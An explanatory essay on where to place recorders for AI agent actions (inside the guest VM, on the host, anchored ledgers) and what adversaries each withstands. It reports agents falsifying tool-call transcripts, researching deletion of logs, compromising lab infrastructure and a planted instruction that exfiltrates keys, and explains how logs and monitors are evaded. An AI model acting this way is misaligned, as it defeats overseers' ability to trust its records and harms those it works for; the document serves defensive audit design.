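# Recording AI Agent Actions from Outside the Virtual Machine

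## Guests, hosts and the places where a recorder can sit

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and contact other computers to finish a task. Because a command can do damage, operators usually confine the agent to a virtual machine or a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs. This environment is called the guest. The host is the machine and software that run it and supply its processor time, memory, disk and network.

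Operators record what agents do so that they can find faults, notice attacks and answer questions after something goes wrong. The simplest record is a file that the agent's software writes next to the agent's own work. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a plain log file of this kind, and a malicious tool can overwrite it. A recorder, the component that observes the agent's actions and writes them down, can instead sit outside the guest, where commands in the guest cannot ordinarily reach it. Moving the recorder also changes what it can observe.

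### One action, from the model to the network

In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a bibliography that mixed real and invented entries and asked it to find the invented ones. Partway through, the model wrote a few lines of Python to look up seven titles in Crossref, a public index of scholarly publications.

The model could not run those lines. In OpenAI's hosted agents, a model only proposes a tool call, which is a structured request for another program to do something (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026, *From model to agent*). At this point the company that serves the model can record the model's input and output text, and its record may hold more than the customer sees. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex receives a readable summary of the model's reasoning together with an encrypted version, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling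 the Codex agent loop*).

The model's proposed command goes next to the harness, which *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines as the software layer that mediates between the model and its environment. The harness passes the command into the guest, waits for the result and adds it to the model's next prompt. This loop repeats until the model's output contains no more tool calls. The transcript is the harness's record of model output, tool calls and tool results, and whoever operates the harness decides what to keep in it.

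Transcripts can have unintended gaps. On OpenAI's hosted service, the model caps the output of each command, and the platform returns the beginning and end with a marker where text is missing. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, Codex replaces the earlier items with a shorter list. A transcript copied from the model's input will lack the material removed in both cases. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that avoids the loss from shortened conversations by keeping an append-only log of the whole session outside both the harness and the model's prompt.

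Inside the guest, a shell (a program that reads command lines) receives the command and starts the Python interpreter as a process, which is a running program with its own memory and the rights of a user account. A process can start others, and those can start more. The harness receives information about them only if a program prints it. In Anthropic's design, for instance, the harness sends the guest a tool name and an input and receives text back. Programs in the guest can keep their own logs, but the agent chose those programs and may have written them.

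To open a network connection, Python must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices for all processes. This request is a system call, which the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page describes as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". The kernel can record which process made the call, which file or host it named and whether it succeeded, and can pass that record to a logging program. Bühler and colleagues used Linux's built-in audit system in this way and found that the few lines of Python had connected to Crossref 35 times, while the transcript listed one action. They excluded frequent calls that name no file, host or program, most of which act on something already open, so their log shows that a process opened a file but not how much of it the process went on to read.

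According to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)*, a process that runs as root, the administrator's account, bypasses all the permission checks that the kernel applies to ordinary processes. An agent with guest root has full administrative control of the guest, including its kernel, so it can interfere with anything the guest records about it.

Which kernel answers the system call depends on the kind of guest. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with a kernel of its own, and the hypervisor is the host software that creates such machines and keeps them apart. A container is a group of processes that the host's kernel separates from the rest; it has no kernel of its own. When a process in a container opens a file, the host's kernel does the work, and a recorder on the host can log the call directly. When the same process runs in a virtual machine, the guest's kernel does the work. The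 host then sees only what that kernel asks of its virtual disk or network card. (Containers and virtual machines also differ in how well they hold against a hostile guest, which is a separate question.)

The Crossref lookup has to leave the guest to reach Crossref's servers. Since the host supplies the network, software on the host can record the destination, time and size of each exchange, although encryption usually hides the content. Xu and colleagues describe a proxy, a relay that all outbound requests from OpenAI's containers must pass through and where the traffic remains observable. Crossref's operators can log the same requests on their own servers. The agent's answer is a small file on the guest's disk, which the host also supplies and can inspect. The Python program's printed output passes through the harness into the transcript.

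### Four places for a recorder

A recorder in the guest has the closest view and produces an in-guest log, which can list processes, files and system calls by name. Bühler and colleagues correctly describe their system as observing the agent "from outside the agent", but their recorder runs inside the same virtual machine, and the system copies the logs to the host only when the run ends. They call the evidence independent of the agent because it does not rely on the agent's account of itself. The evidence stays independent only as long as no process the agent starts gains root in the guest.

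The harness is the natural place to record what the model had in its context when it acted, because no observer lower in the stack can record the prompt alongside the action. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) built a research tool that logs the complete context before each model call, every tool call and every change to workspace files, without exposing the logging component to the agent. The harness may run inside or outside the guest, depending on the installation. Anthropic's engineers first ran the harness, session log and command environment in a single container, where the agent's commands could reach the transcript that recorded them. They later moved the harness out. Even a safely placed harness may be faulty or badly configured, which is why *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it brittle to rely on recording inside the agent's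 own software.

A recorder on the host, below the guest, produces a host-side log, which is any record made by software outside the guest. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents an early open-source example from a small developer. Each job runs in a virtual machine with no network card, and its only ways out are a few channels to a program on the host. That program handles incoming commands, outgoing connections and the files returned at the end. A separate signing program approves and signs what passes. The design treats everything in the guest as hostile and assumes the host can be trusted, which needs its own justification.

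In the bibliography task, such a recorder would list the connections to Crossref and the changed answer file. If the agent started the Python process from inside the machine, the recorder would not list that process or the files it read. Ghosh states that processes started by a command inside the machine appear in the record only where they cross one of the channels. For most encrypted connections, the host can read the destination and the server name but not what the agent sent.

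A separate machine or service can store copies of entries that a recorder elsewhere has written, which protects them but adds no new observation. Or it can take part in the action and keep its own record, as a mail server does when it delivers a message. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a constructed case with three writers: the agent, a server that grants permissions, and a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. The gateway's log is valuable because the agent does not write it. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns against treating a source as independent merely because it is distinct from another. A remote service that files whatever the agent reports, for example, holds only the agent's account.

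Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that most logging methods work from inside the agent's software, while a smaller group observes at an outer boundary. The outside methods catch activity that the inner ones miss, but they record less of the agent's context, so someone must work out afterwards which tool call caused which connection. Few of the surveyed methods combine the two kinds of record, which seems a missed opportunity because each fills gaps in the other.

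### Completeness, integrity and accuracy

The reliability of a log consists of at least three separate properties, and a recorder can secure one without improving the others.

A record is complete if it contains every event of the stated kind. The kind has to be stated because a complete list of outbound connections may contain no files. A record has integrity if it is unchanged since the recorder wrote it, and it is accurate if the events in it happened as described. Zhao points to an international auditing standard that draws a similar distinction between occurrence (the recorded events took place) and completeness (all events are in the record).

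Integrity tools are the most developed. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades integrity in four levels, from lowest to highest: records that anyone can change unnoticed, logs that accept only additions, logs whose entries are mathematically linked, and digitally signed entries that an outsider can check. None of these levels covers whether the recorder missed anything. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a system for making alterations detectable, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

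A log can also lose records without an attacker. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. Signing the surviving entries would not have recovered the lost ones. A reader usually can't detect such a loss from the log alone, because an unrecorded event leaves no damaged entry behind. Zhao proposes comparing the log with a second record that the agent does not write and that every relevant action must reach.

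The same comparison tests accuracy. In Zhao's case, the agent's log lists an email sent at 10:02:14. The permission server had logged a person's approval for the same recipient and attachment three seconds earlier. The mail gateway logged delivery one second after the email was sent, and the digital fingerprint it computed independently for the attachment matched. A false entry in the agent's log, whether accidental or deliberate, would have had to agree with both other logs to go unnoticed. With the agent's log alone, a valid signature would show only that the agent's software wrote the entry and that nobody had changed it since.

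In a variant of the bibliography task, the transcript was accurate and unaltered, but it was a badly incomplete record of which files the agent's commands opened and which hosts they contacted. Bühler and colleagues planted an instruction in the agent's guidance files that led it to run a helper script. The script sent private keys to an outside server and then carried out the check that the task called for. The transcript recorded one command that finished successfully. It left out the key file and the outside server, both of which appeared in the log of system calls. But that log sat in the guest until the end of the run, so its integrity depended on nothing in the guest having tampered with it first.

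### What a record of actions cannot contain

Even a record that passes every one of these tests holds only events, and a recorder cannot observe the agent's intent. Bühler and colleagues looked at tasks on which all three of the agent's runs had passed the benchmark's tests, and found that in 7% of cases the agent had read the benchmark's grading files. A system-call log can show that a process opened those files, but not whether the agent was looking for the answers or came across them while searching the disk for something else.

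An investigator should read the model's written reasoning where a transcript includes it, but that reasoning is more output from the same model. Recording it proves that the model produced those words, but not that they describe what led to the action. Readable reasoning is often missing because some providers return it in encrypted form. Wang and colleagues discuss a system that reconstructs plausible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. They note that the result is inference, which puts it further from the evidence than anything the agent emitted.

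The limit also applies to the people in the record. In another of Zhao's constructed examples, the agent's chat interface logged a user's confirmation before an email was sent. Even a complete set of records would not show what the user understood and intended when confirming. Ghosh describes a corresponding limit for the agent's work as a whole, since verification establishes that a record is intact but not that the job was correct or benign.

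## Deciding whom the record must withstand

The system-call log from the bibliography task was good evidence as long as no process the agent started gained root in the guest. It would not have satisfied an auditor who suspected the machine's owner of editing the log afterwards. Anyone building a recorder therefore needs a threat model, which states who might want to falsify the record and which parts of the system they could control.

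Five adversaries cover most situations, and three kinds of record are worth testing against them. The guest's kernel or a root program writes the in-guest log, while the host-side log stays on the host. The anchored log is a host-side log whose recorder regularly deposits a digest with a separate party. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from the entries, and it no longer matches them if anyone changes an entry.

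### Five adversaries

An agent with ordinary user rights can change its own files and start programs, but the guest's kernel blocks most other actions. An in-guest log is safe from this agent if a different account owns both the log and the logging program. The plain log file that many agents write beside their own work does not meet this condition. Host-side and anchored logs are also safe from an ordinary user. But a kernel flaw or a carelessly stored password can give the agent root partway through a run, and the log may not show when that happened.

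Once the agent has guest root, it can stop the in-guest recorder, delete entries or write false ones. In *ReVirt*, Dunlap, King and colleagues note the irony that loggers work best when the kernel is not compromised, although people keep audit logs for when it is. Entries that left the guest before the agent gained root are still sound, but investigators cannot identify them without knowing when it gained root.

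The host-side log remains good evidence of what crossed the boundary, such as a network connection. It is weaker evidence of anything the host infers from the guest's contents. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) proposed detecting break-ins by reading a guest's memory from outside. It advised designers to treat everything from the guest as "tainted", meaning possibly misleading or even harmful to the program reading it. If the agent has rearranged the guest kernel's data, the host may record the wrong list of processes even though the log itself is intact.

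An agent that has reached the host controls the recorder, its files and, through the host, the guest. It can rewrite both local logs, including entries from before the break-in, so neither can be trusted. This is a practical concern, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models under evaluation compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure in July 2026.

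A log anchored in an outside ledger keeps part of its value even after an attacker takes over the recorder. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) runs its recorder in a separate, hardware-protected virtual machine and sends the records in batches to a ledger that accepts additions but never changes or removes an entry. An attacker who takes over the recorder and its keys cannot rewrite existing entries but can add new ones, so entries written after the takeover carry no guarantee. Records of some file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address look-ups from the last few seconds before the takeover may not have reached the ledger. This gap does not affect new encrypted web connections, because the system opens each one only after the ledger holds its record.

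The same reasoning applies to a recorder on an ordinary host. A digest alone is enough to detect a missing entry but not to recover it, so Abdollahi and colleagues deposit as many of the records as fit along with the digest.

A host operator with an interest in the record could be a company that expects a lawsuit or one employee who wants to hide a mistake. This adversary controls the host from the start, so no part of the record predates that control. The operator can edit the host-side log directly and the in-guest log through the guest's disk. Anchoring stops the operator from revising an entry after its deposit, which helps when nobody foresaw that the entry would become embarrassing. It doesn't help if the operator left out an event or falsified an entry before the deposit. An operator could also anchor two different logs and later produce the more convenient one, unless readers know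 in advance which log counts.

Finally, there is the outside reader who trusts none of them, such as a court, a regulator or an injured customer. This reader has to allow for everything above, including the possibility that the agent reached the host and the operator then removed the evidence. To this reader, the two local logs are statements by an interested party. The anchored log proves that its entries existed when the operator deposited the digest and have not changed since, but only if the ledger is honest and run by someone other than the operator, and the reader consults it directly. To establish that the entries are complete and accurate, the reader needs either a second record from a source the operator does not control, such as the mail gateway in Zhao's example, or hardware attestation of the recorder's software, which confidential virtual machines can provide.

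| Adversary | In-guest log | Host-side log | Anchored host-side log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with ordinary user rights | Good, if another account owns the log and the recorder | Good for what crosses the boundary | Good for what crosses the boundary |
| Agent with guest root | Good only for entries that left the guest before the agent gained root | Good for what crosses the boundary, doubtful for what the host infers from the guest's memory or disk | Same as the host-side log |
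| Agent that has reached the host | Not good | Not good, even for earlier entries | Good for entries deposited before the takeover, not for later ones |
| Host operator with an interest in the record | Not good | Not good | Shows that nobody revised an entry after its deposit, but not that the entries are true or complete |
| Outside reader who trusts none of them | Not good | Not good | Same as for the interested operator, if an independent party runs the ledger |

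As long as the agent stays confined to the guest, moving the recorder outside provides most of the protection and anchoring adds little. Anchoring becomes important when the host itself may be compromised or when readers have reason to doubt the host's owner.

### The classic case for trusting the host

The table assumes that an agent will find the host much harder to take over than the guest. The classic argument for this comes from a 2001 proposal to move a computer's operating system and nearly all its programs into a virtual machine. The real machine would run only the hypervisor, a host operating system and a few services, including logging. According to the proposal, existing logging had two faults: an intruder who took over a machine could switch it off, and nobody could predict which details a later investigation would need.

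They protected the recorder from the intruder by placing it outside the guest, in the hypervisor. Software in the guest interacts with the hypervisor through a narrow interface, essentially the instruction set of a processor, and the hypervisor is far smaller than an operating system. Trusting it is therefore much like trusting the processor. Even an intruder who replaces the guest's entire operating system cannot tamper with a recorder that sits below it. Logging inside the operating system looked less reliable. One Linux kernel release from 2000 had at least seven security holes, and an intruder could also try to crash the machine before the last entries reached the disk.

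To recover the missing details, they proposed recording enough to run the whole machine again. Most of what a computer does follows from its starting state, so the host can save that state once and then log only the unpredictable parts, which are data arriving from outside and the exact timing of certain events. An investigator could replay the run and look for things that nobody had thought to log. They admitted that the host would see disk blocks and memory rather than the files and processes an investigator wants, and that translating one into the other might become impossible if the intruder had modified the guest's operating system.

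Garfinkel and Rosenblum acknowledge that their security argument depends on the hypervisor being difficult to compromise. They think this assumption is reasonable because a hypervisor has a simpler and better specified interface than an operating system. Its protection rules are also simpler, since it has to keep guests apart but not manage sharing between them. It can also be small, and they cite two research hypervisors of around 30,000 lines of code.

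That line count is low partly because the research hypervisors had no file system or network software. Garfinkel and Rosenblum anticipate the objection that logging and remote administration need this software. They reply that such functions run in a separate administrative virtual machine, so a break-in there does limited damage. This is a fair defence of the hypervisor but a weak one for the recorder. A recorder mostly stores files and sends them over a network, so it belongs in the administrative virtual machine, where a break-in is enough to ruin the record.

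The relevant measure is therefore the size of the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. In Airlock, the service that keeps the log has only 1,731 lines of code, but it runs on a Linux kernel, which Abdollahi and colleagues rightly include in the trusted computing base.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum also list ways their own assumption could fail. They expected programming errors mostly in device drivers, which often check their inputs less carefully than the hypervisor does. Some virtual environments of the time were built for debugging and never provided secure isolation. The monitoring program is also a risk because it reads data prepared by a hostile guest, and their prototype used analysis tools written in a language prone to memory errors. Their remedy was to give the monitor as few rights as possible and separate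 it from the hypervisor.

### Four conditions on the host

The case for recording from the host is persuasive when the guest has only a narrow interface to the host, the host runs little else, the agent cannot obtain the host's credentials, and the operator wants a true record. Many installations do not meet all four conditions.

The interface tends to widen as people make the guest more useful. A shared folder or an internal package server gives the agent a target outside the guest, even when the hypervisor is sound. The OpenAI models exploited flaws in shared infrastructure of this kind. An agent that takes over a shared service has a foothold beyond the boundary, and any log kept on that service is no longer reliable. A builder should count every service the guest can reach as part of the interface, even those on other machines.

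A host that runs a lot of other software can be attacked without going through the guest. Garfinkel and Rosenblum give the example of a hypervisor running on an ordinary operating system, where an outsider can attack the system's network software. They recommend using a hypervisor without network software or turning that software off, but a recorder that sends its entries elsewhere has to keep at least one connection open.

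Ordinary administration also causes problems. In a later paper, *When Virtual is Harder than Real*, Garfinkel and Rosenblum warned that people can create, change and distribute virtual machines so easily that older assumptions about how many machines there are and how they are updated no longer hold. Someone may start a new guest and forget to connect it to the recorder, and the log of the other guests would still look normal.

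An agent that holds a password for the host's management interface or for the log store can log in without breaking the isolation. Gertler and colleagues distinguish a permission failure inside an intact sandbox from a failure of the sandbox itself. A stolen host credential can turn the first into the second while every technical barrier works as designed. Airlock keeps real credentials outside the agent's machine and gives the agent fake ones, which the supervising software swaps for the real ones in requests to approved destinations. Some risk remains, because a destination may repeat the real credential in its response.

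Shared credentials damage the record even if nobody steals them. OpenAI had issued one credential for its internal package service to many workloads. When several agents use the same credential, the service's log may not show which one made a request.

No improvement to the software can protect the record from an operator who does not want it to be true, because the operator can switch the recorder off for an hour, narrow what it collects, or hand over only part of the result.

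### Trusting the software and trusting its owner

A laboratory investigating its own agent and a regulator reading that laboratory's logs may look at the same files, but they need different guarantees. The laboratory can inspect the host, knows who had access to it, and as an organisation gains nothing from deceiving itself, so its main worry is whether the agent reached the recorder. A regulator who fully trusts the hypervisor may still have no reason to believe that the laboratory handed over everything.

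Different audiences also need different contents in the record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that accountability requires an audience that can question, judge and demand correction, and that a log is evidence only within such a procedure. Developers need detailed traces and the state of the environment. Auditors need to know where the record came from, which permissions applied and which version of the policy was in force. The paper adds that a full trace can expose sensitive data. This gives an honest owner a legitimate reason to withhold material, and the regulator has to decide whether that was the owner's real reason.

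METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the July 2026 events at OpenAI, is an example. Two members of METR, a research organisation, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI agents. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, supplied the transcripts and attested that they were unredacted. It could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR noticed no sign of redaction in the transcripts, took no payment, and received further data when it asked. These facts are good reasons to trust OpenAI's conduct, and so to take the findings seriously, but a reader who distrusted OpenAI from the start would want more evidence.

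METR's findings show that trusting records to be unaltered is different from trusting OpenAI to have selected them fairly. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered a collection of messages they had exchanged, but could not rule it out. OpenAI had gathered the messages on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrative access to the system that held them, and the investigation did not cover the transcripts from that later break-in. Regularly depositing a digest of the messages with an outside party could have shown whether messages covered by a digest from before the break-in had changed, but not whether OpenAI's selection of transcripts was fair.

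METR tested the selection for gaps by drawing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. This is a sensible check for accidental loss, but because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, it would not reliably expose material that someone had left out of both.

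Investigators cannot answer some questions from any record of actions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes. To answer these questions, they would need the developer's training records and staff, so they depend on the developer's cooperation however well the recorder is built.

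### A company running a coding agent

Suppose a software company lets an agent edit its code, install packages and run tests. The company worries mainly about mistakes and about hostile instructions, hidden in a web page or a package, that could turn the agent against it. Installing packages often requires root, and an attacker might gain it anyway, so the company should assume from the start that the agent has root inside the virtual machine. The agent could also reach the host, but this is less likely because nobody has given it the task of breaking out. The company's own engineers will read the record to find out what happened.

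This calls for a recorder on the host, placed on the guest's only outbound network path. The harness should also run outside the guest, so that the agent can't reach the transcript. A log inside the guest is still worth having for its detail, provided that the host copies entries out as they appear and investigators remember that anyone with root access in the guest could have falsified them.

The host-side log will miss some of the most likely accidents. An agent with permission to change the company's code repository can delete the wrong branch without escaping the virtual machine, and the host may record only an encrypted connection to an approved address. The repository's own log will contain the deletion, so the company should keep that log under an account that the agent's credentials cannot administer.

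A developer's laptop is a poor host for the agent because it runs many other programs besides the guest and usually holds its owner's passwords. The developer is also the operator, and may want to hide who approved a disastrous command. When the agent runs on a laptop, the recorder should therefore forward its entries immediately to a company server where developers cannot edit them. Anchoring the record with an outside party is optional for internal use, but worthwhile if a customer or an insurer may later dispute the record. The anchoring must be in place before the dispute begins.

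### A laboratory testing a model's hacking ability

In a hacking evaluation, the laboratory asks the model to break into software and often disables safeguards that would make it refuse. The laboratory should expect the agent to gain root in the guest within minutes and plan for the possibility that it reaches the host. The agent may also target the record itself. METR found that agents at OpenAI researched how to falsify or delete their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had solved the task. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, although all the cases METR found were small trials and easy to spot.

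A recorder on the host is necessary here but not sufficient, because the laboratory has to assume that the host may be compromised. The host should only run the evaluation and send each entry immediately to a separate machine. That machine should accept new entries and refuse every other request from the host. Its administrative credentials should exist nowhere in the evaluation environment. Where agents share a service, the laboratory needs to record the traffic from a point that the service does not control, since the agents may take over the service and its logs.

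The time between deposits determines how much an agent can erase after reaching the host. With a deposit every minute, it could erase up to a minute of activity, and a program can do a lot in that time. The laboratory can shorten the interval, or follow Airlock and hold back each new outside connection until its record is safe. It should also stop the guest when the recorder stops. In Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, the hypervisor could suspend the guest until the monitor allowed it to continue. A company whose customers are waiting may find such pauses too disruptive, but an evaluation can usually resume later.

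These measures serve the laboratory's own investigators. If the laboratory also wants a regulator to rely on the record, an independent party should hold the deposits and receive them during the run, before anyone knows whether the results are embarrassing. The regulator should choose which runs and dates to examine. The laboratory would still control what the recorder writes down. A regulator who will not accept this needs a recorder that an outsider operates on the evaluation's only network path, or one whose software can be verified through hardware attestation.

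## Comparing a log kept inside the guest with one kept outside

The software company with the coding agent would keep a log inside the guest for the detail it provides. Such a log can record which program deleted a file and the exact command that started the program, which a recorder on the host usually can't. How far an investigator can rely on that detail depends on what happens to an entry after the kernel creates it and before someone reads it.

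### How the Linux audit system writes an entry

Linux's built-in audit system, which Bühler and colleagues used for the bibliography task, is a typical in-guest recorder. An administrator gives it rules, such as to record every new process and network connection. When a process makes a system call, kernel code called a hook compares the call with these rules. If a rule matches, the kernel logs the time, the process, the user account, and the call's arguments and result.

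The kernel holds the entry in a memory buffer until a daemon, a program that runs permanently in the background, collects it. According to Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, the kernel only generates entries, while the daemon runs with root rights, writes the entries to root-owned files, and passes them to administrators on request. The process that made the system call normally continues without waiting for its entry to reach the disk.

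In a virtual machine, these parts sit inside the guest, so an agent with guest root controls them all. It can change the rules, restart the daemon and delete old files, as administrators do in normal maintenance. The hook and the buffer belong to the kernel, which guest root also controls. Gandhi and colleagues therefore treat every entry created after an attacker takes over the kernel as worthless, and every earlier entry still on the machine as open to alteration.

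Sending log entries to another machine protects those that arrive before an attacker takes over the guest, but sending takes time. The fastest existing design that Gandhi and colleagues examined could leave an entry unprotected for up to 15 milliseconds, while a simple attack on their test machine needed only about 5 milliseconds to tamper with the log. Their system, OmniLog, copies each entry into memory that the operating system cannot reach before letting the system call proceed. This protects entries made before a takeover. But the guest's kernel still generates the entries, so those made after a takeover are as unreliable as in any other in-guest log.

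### Losses on a busy machine

An in-guest log can be badly incomplete even if nobody attacks it. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares what audit systems do when events arrive faster than the daemon can process them. The Linux audit system has one buffer and one thread to empty it, and it drops events when that thread falls behind. Sysdig, a commercial tool, has a separate buffer for each processor core but still only one thread to empty them. When Jiang and colleagues ran a program that produced a very large number of events, Sysdig lost up to 90% of them, which is a worst case for one tool under extreme load rather than a normal loss rate.

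The daemon treats all events alike, so a program that causes an overload can make the log lose another program's entries, even without root access. A coding agent might well do this by accident when it compiles a large project or runs thousands of tests.

Some audit systems avoid the loss by taking as much processor time as they need to keep every event. In the same tests, these systems slowed other applications by up to 59.1% on average. Jiang and colleagues' system, NoDrop, gives each thread its own buffer and makes that thread process its own entries when the buffer is full, so a busy program mostly slows itself down. NoDrop recorded every event and slowed three popular applications by an average of 4.0%, however much load the busy program produced. Its design assumes that the part inside the kernel is intact, so it solves the problem of overload but not that of guest root.

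Events can also be missing because no audit rule covered them. Gandhi and colleagues collected 164 published programs that attack the Linux kernel, listed the system calls in each, and checked them against seven sets of audit rules. The rules came from security standards, a Microsoft security product and earlier research. The best set covered, on average, 15.4% of an attack's system calls. With five of the seven sets, more than 40% of the attacks would have left no log entry.

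This result comes from comparing lists without running an attack, and it covers only the calls that exploit the kernel. The same rules may work well for recording which files an agent opened and which hosts it contacted. But the result is important for anyone deciding which entries to trust, because the log may not include the step by which an agent gained control of the kernel.

Recording every system call with the standard Linux logging system adds a lot of overhead. When Gandhi and colleagues tried it with memcached, a program that keeps data in memory for other programs to fetch, they measured an overhead of 261%, and a 60-second benchmark produced 2.2 GiB of logs. Memcached made more than 66,000 system calls per second on each processor core. The kernel turned each call into a text entry of several hundred bytes and sent it to the logging daemon through a channel that could not keep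 up. Even when the entries were discarded instead of sent, memcached handled a third less work than it did without logging.

Much of this slowdown comes from how Linux implements logging, not from logging inside the guest as such. OmniLog, which uses compact entries and a separate buffer for each core, slowed a range of real programs by an average of 3.2% on one type of processor and 3.6% on another while recording all system calls. The corresponding figure for the standard Linux system works out to about 29%.

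All of these measurements come from servers and desktop programs. An agent's average load is probably lower because it spends much of its time waiting for the model, but its commands come in bursts, and the log loses entries when a burst fills the buffer. A builder therefore can't rely on the loss rate from either study and has to measure it with the agent's own workload.

### What the guest can record and the host cannot

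Despite these losses, an in-guest log is hard to replace. Suppose an agent uses a command-line program to download a web page. The guest kernel can record the program's name, the account it runs under, the process that started it and its full arguments, including the web address and any search terms in it. Only the encrypted connection is visible from the host. If the program then writes the page to a file and a second program reads it, the in-guest log can connect the two programs through the file's path, while only changed blocks on a virtual disk are visible from the host.

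A recorder in the guest can also capture data before it is encrypted, if it is attached to the program or to the library that does the encryption. The Linux audit system doesn't do this by itself, because most programs encrypt their data before passing it to the kernel, and the system records a call's arguments rather than the data sent. To get the same data from the host, an operator would have to decrypt the connection at a proxy or search the guest's memory.

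In-guest logging is also easy to start, since the audit system comes with Linux and a short list of rules adds little overhead on a lightly loaded machine. Recording network traffic on the host adds little overhead too, because the host already has to carry that traffic. Host-side recording adds more overhead when it has to reconstruct details that the guest's kernel already has.

| | In-guest log | Host-side log |
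|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Can cover anything the rules select, but may lose entries under load | Can cover everything that crosses a recorded channel, but little that stays inside the guest |
| Accuracy | Good while the guest's kernel is intact | Good for what the host itself carries out, doubtful for anything it takes from the guest |
| Integrity | Lost once an agent has guest root, except for entries already copied out | Holds until someone takes over the host or its operator alters the record |
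| Detail | Programs, arguments, accounts and file paths, and plain text with additional software | Destinations, times, sizes and disk blocks, and content only where nothing encrypts it |
| Cost | Low for a few rules, high on standard Linux for all system calls | Low for network traffic, higher for interpreting memory or disk |
| Privacy | May contain passwords, access keys and personal data | Usually less content, but one log may cover several guests and their users |

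Recording full command arguments makes an in-guest log more useful but creates a privacy risk, because people and agents sometimes put passwords or access keys directly into commands, and the log stores them. An agent that gains guest root can read these old secrets, including some that nobody meant to give it. This is a further reason to copy entries out of the guest quickly and delete the local files. The copies also need strict access rules.

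A host-side log of destinations and sizes contains fewer secrets than an in-guest log, but a list of every site a person's agent visited can still reveal a lot about that person. If the operator decrypts traffic at a proxy, the host-side log becomes as sensitive as the in-guest one.

### The altered transcripts of July 2026

A transcript may depend on both sides of the isolation boundary, although the table puts each log on only one. When the harness runs outside the guest, the transcript is a host-side log that the agent can't reach. The harness can directly record the commands it sends, but it relies on software inside the guest to run them and return the results. If the agent controls that software, the transcript may contain a false result even though no one has tampered with the file.

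Agents at OpenAI caused false entries of this kind in July 2026, during the hacking evaluation in which some of them went on to attack the company Hugging Face. These entries are the falsified tool calls that METR found in roughly 7% of the transcripts (at least 96). One transcript shows the agent running a command that never ran. The command should have printed the word "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows a different word as the output and the command returning at once.

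METR claims that agents falsified these transcripts "in some places", and only in small trials. The count came from an AI model that searched all the transcripts. METR knew of cases the search had missed, so it expected the true share to be somewhat higher. The investigators also looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but they could not rule it out, since a good enough falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. They considered this unlikely because they would have expected to see some cases of middling severity too, which is a reasonable argument but not a strong one.

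To falsify a transcript, the agents first had to take steps that the transcript recorded. Any output an agent received also appeared there. An investigator who read the transcript from the beginning could therefore see that something was wrong, even though a later entry, read by itself, was false.

Many agents also tried to alter their transcripts' records of earlier actions, and recording from outside worked much better against this. Agents commonly edited log files inside their containers, but a different mechanism produced the transcripts that METR read, so the edits did not affect those transcripts. METR found no case up to 13 July in which an agent changed an earlier entry in the real transcript, though again it could not rule one out.

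OpenAI's account seems to conflict with METR's. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This statement appears in a passage about models that find unintended ways to score well. It covers only the attempts that OpenAI observed, and the passage doesn't specify which runs or logs the statement covers. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the scope of the investigation.

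Both claims can be true if OpenAI means that nobody changed the logs after the harness wrote them. The harness recorded the text it received, and the graders and monitors saw that record. This is consistent with METR's report, which did not find any altered earlier entries.

Both claims can also be true if the monitors read some other record that was not falsified. OpenAI's report doesn't describe such a record. METR guessed that a grader looking for improper solutions would have used the same kind of transcript that METR had. This evaluation had no grader that read transcripts, so the uncertainty is about what the monitors read. If they read the transcripts that METR reviewed, and if "affected" includes a result that was false from the start, then OpenAI's claim is wrong.

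The published wording is ambiguous, but OpenAI was most likely writing about changes to stored logs. If so, its statement is true but much less reassuring than it sounds, because a monitor that reads an unaltered transcript can still conclude that a command ran when it did not.

The small scale of the falsification is not reassuring either. METR found that at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 50% did under a looser definition. Those that explained themselves wanted to deceive an automated scorer, and both METR and OpenAI found little sign of attempts to deceive people. The agents mostly wrote openly about what they were doing, which made the cases easier to find. An agent that wanted to mislead a human investigator would have had more reason to hide its preparations and to falsify something important.

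An entry in a safely stored transcript proves that the harness sent a particular command and received particular text in reply. To show that the command ran and produced that text, an investigator needs either good reason to believe that the agent did not control the software that handled the command and returned the reply, or a second record that does not depend on that software.

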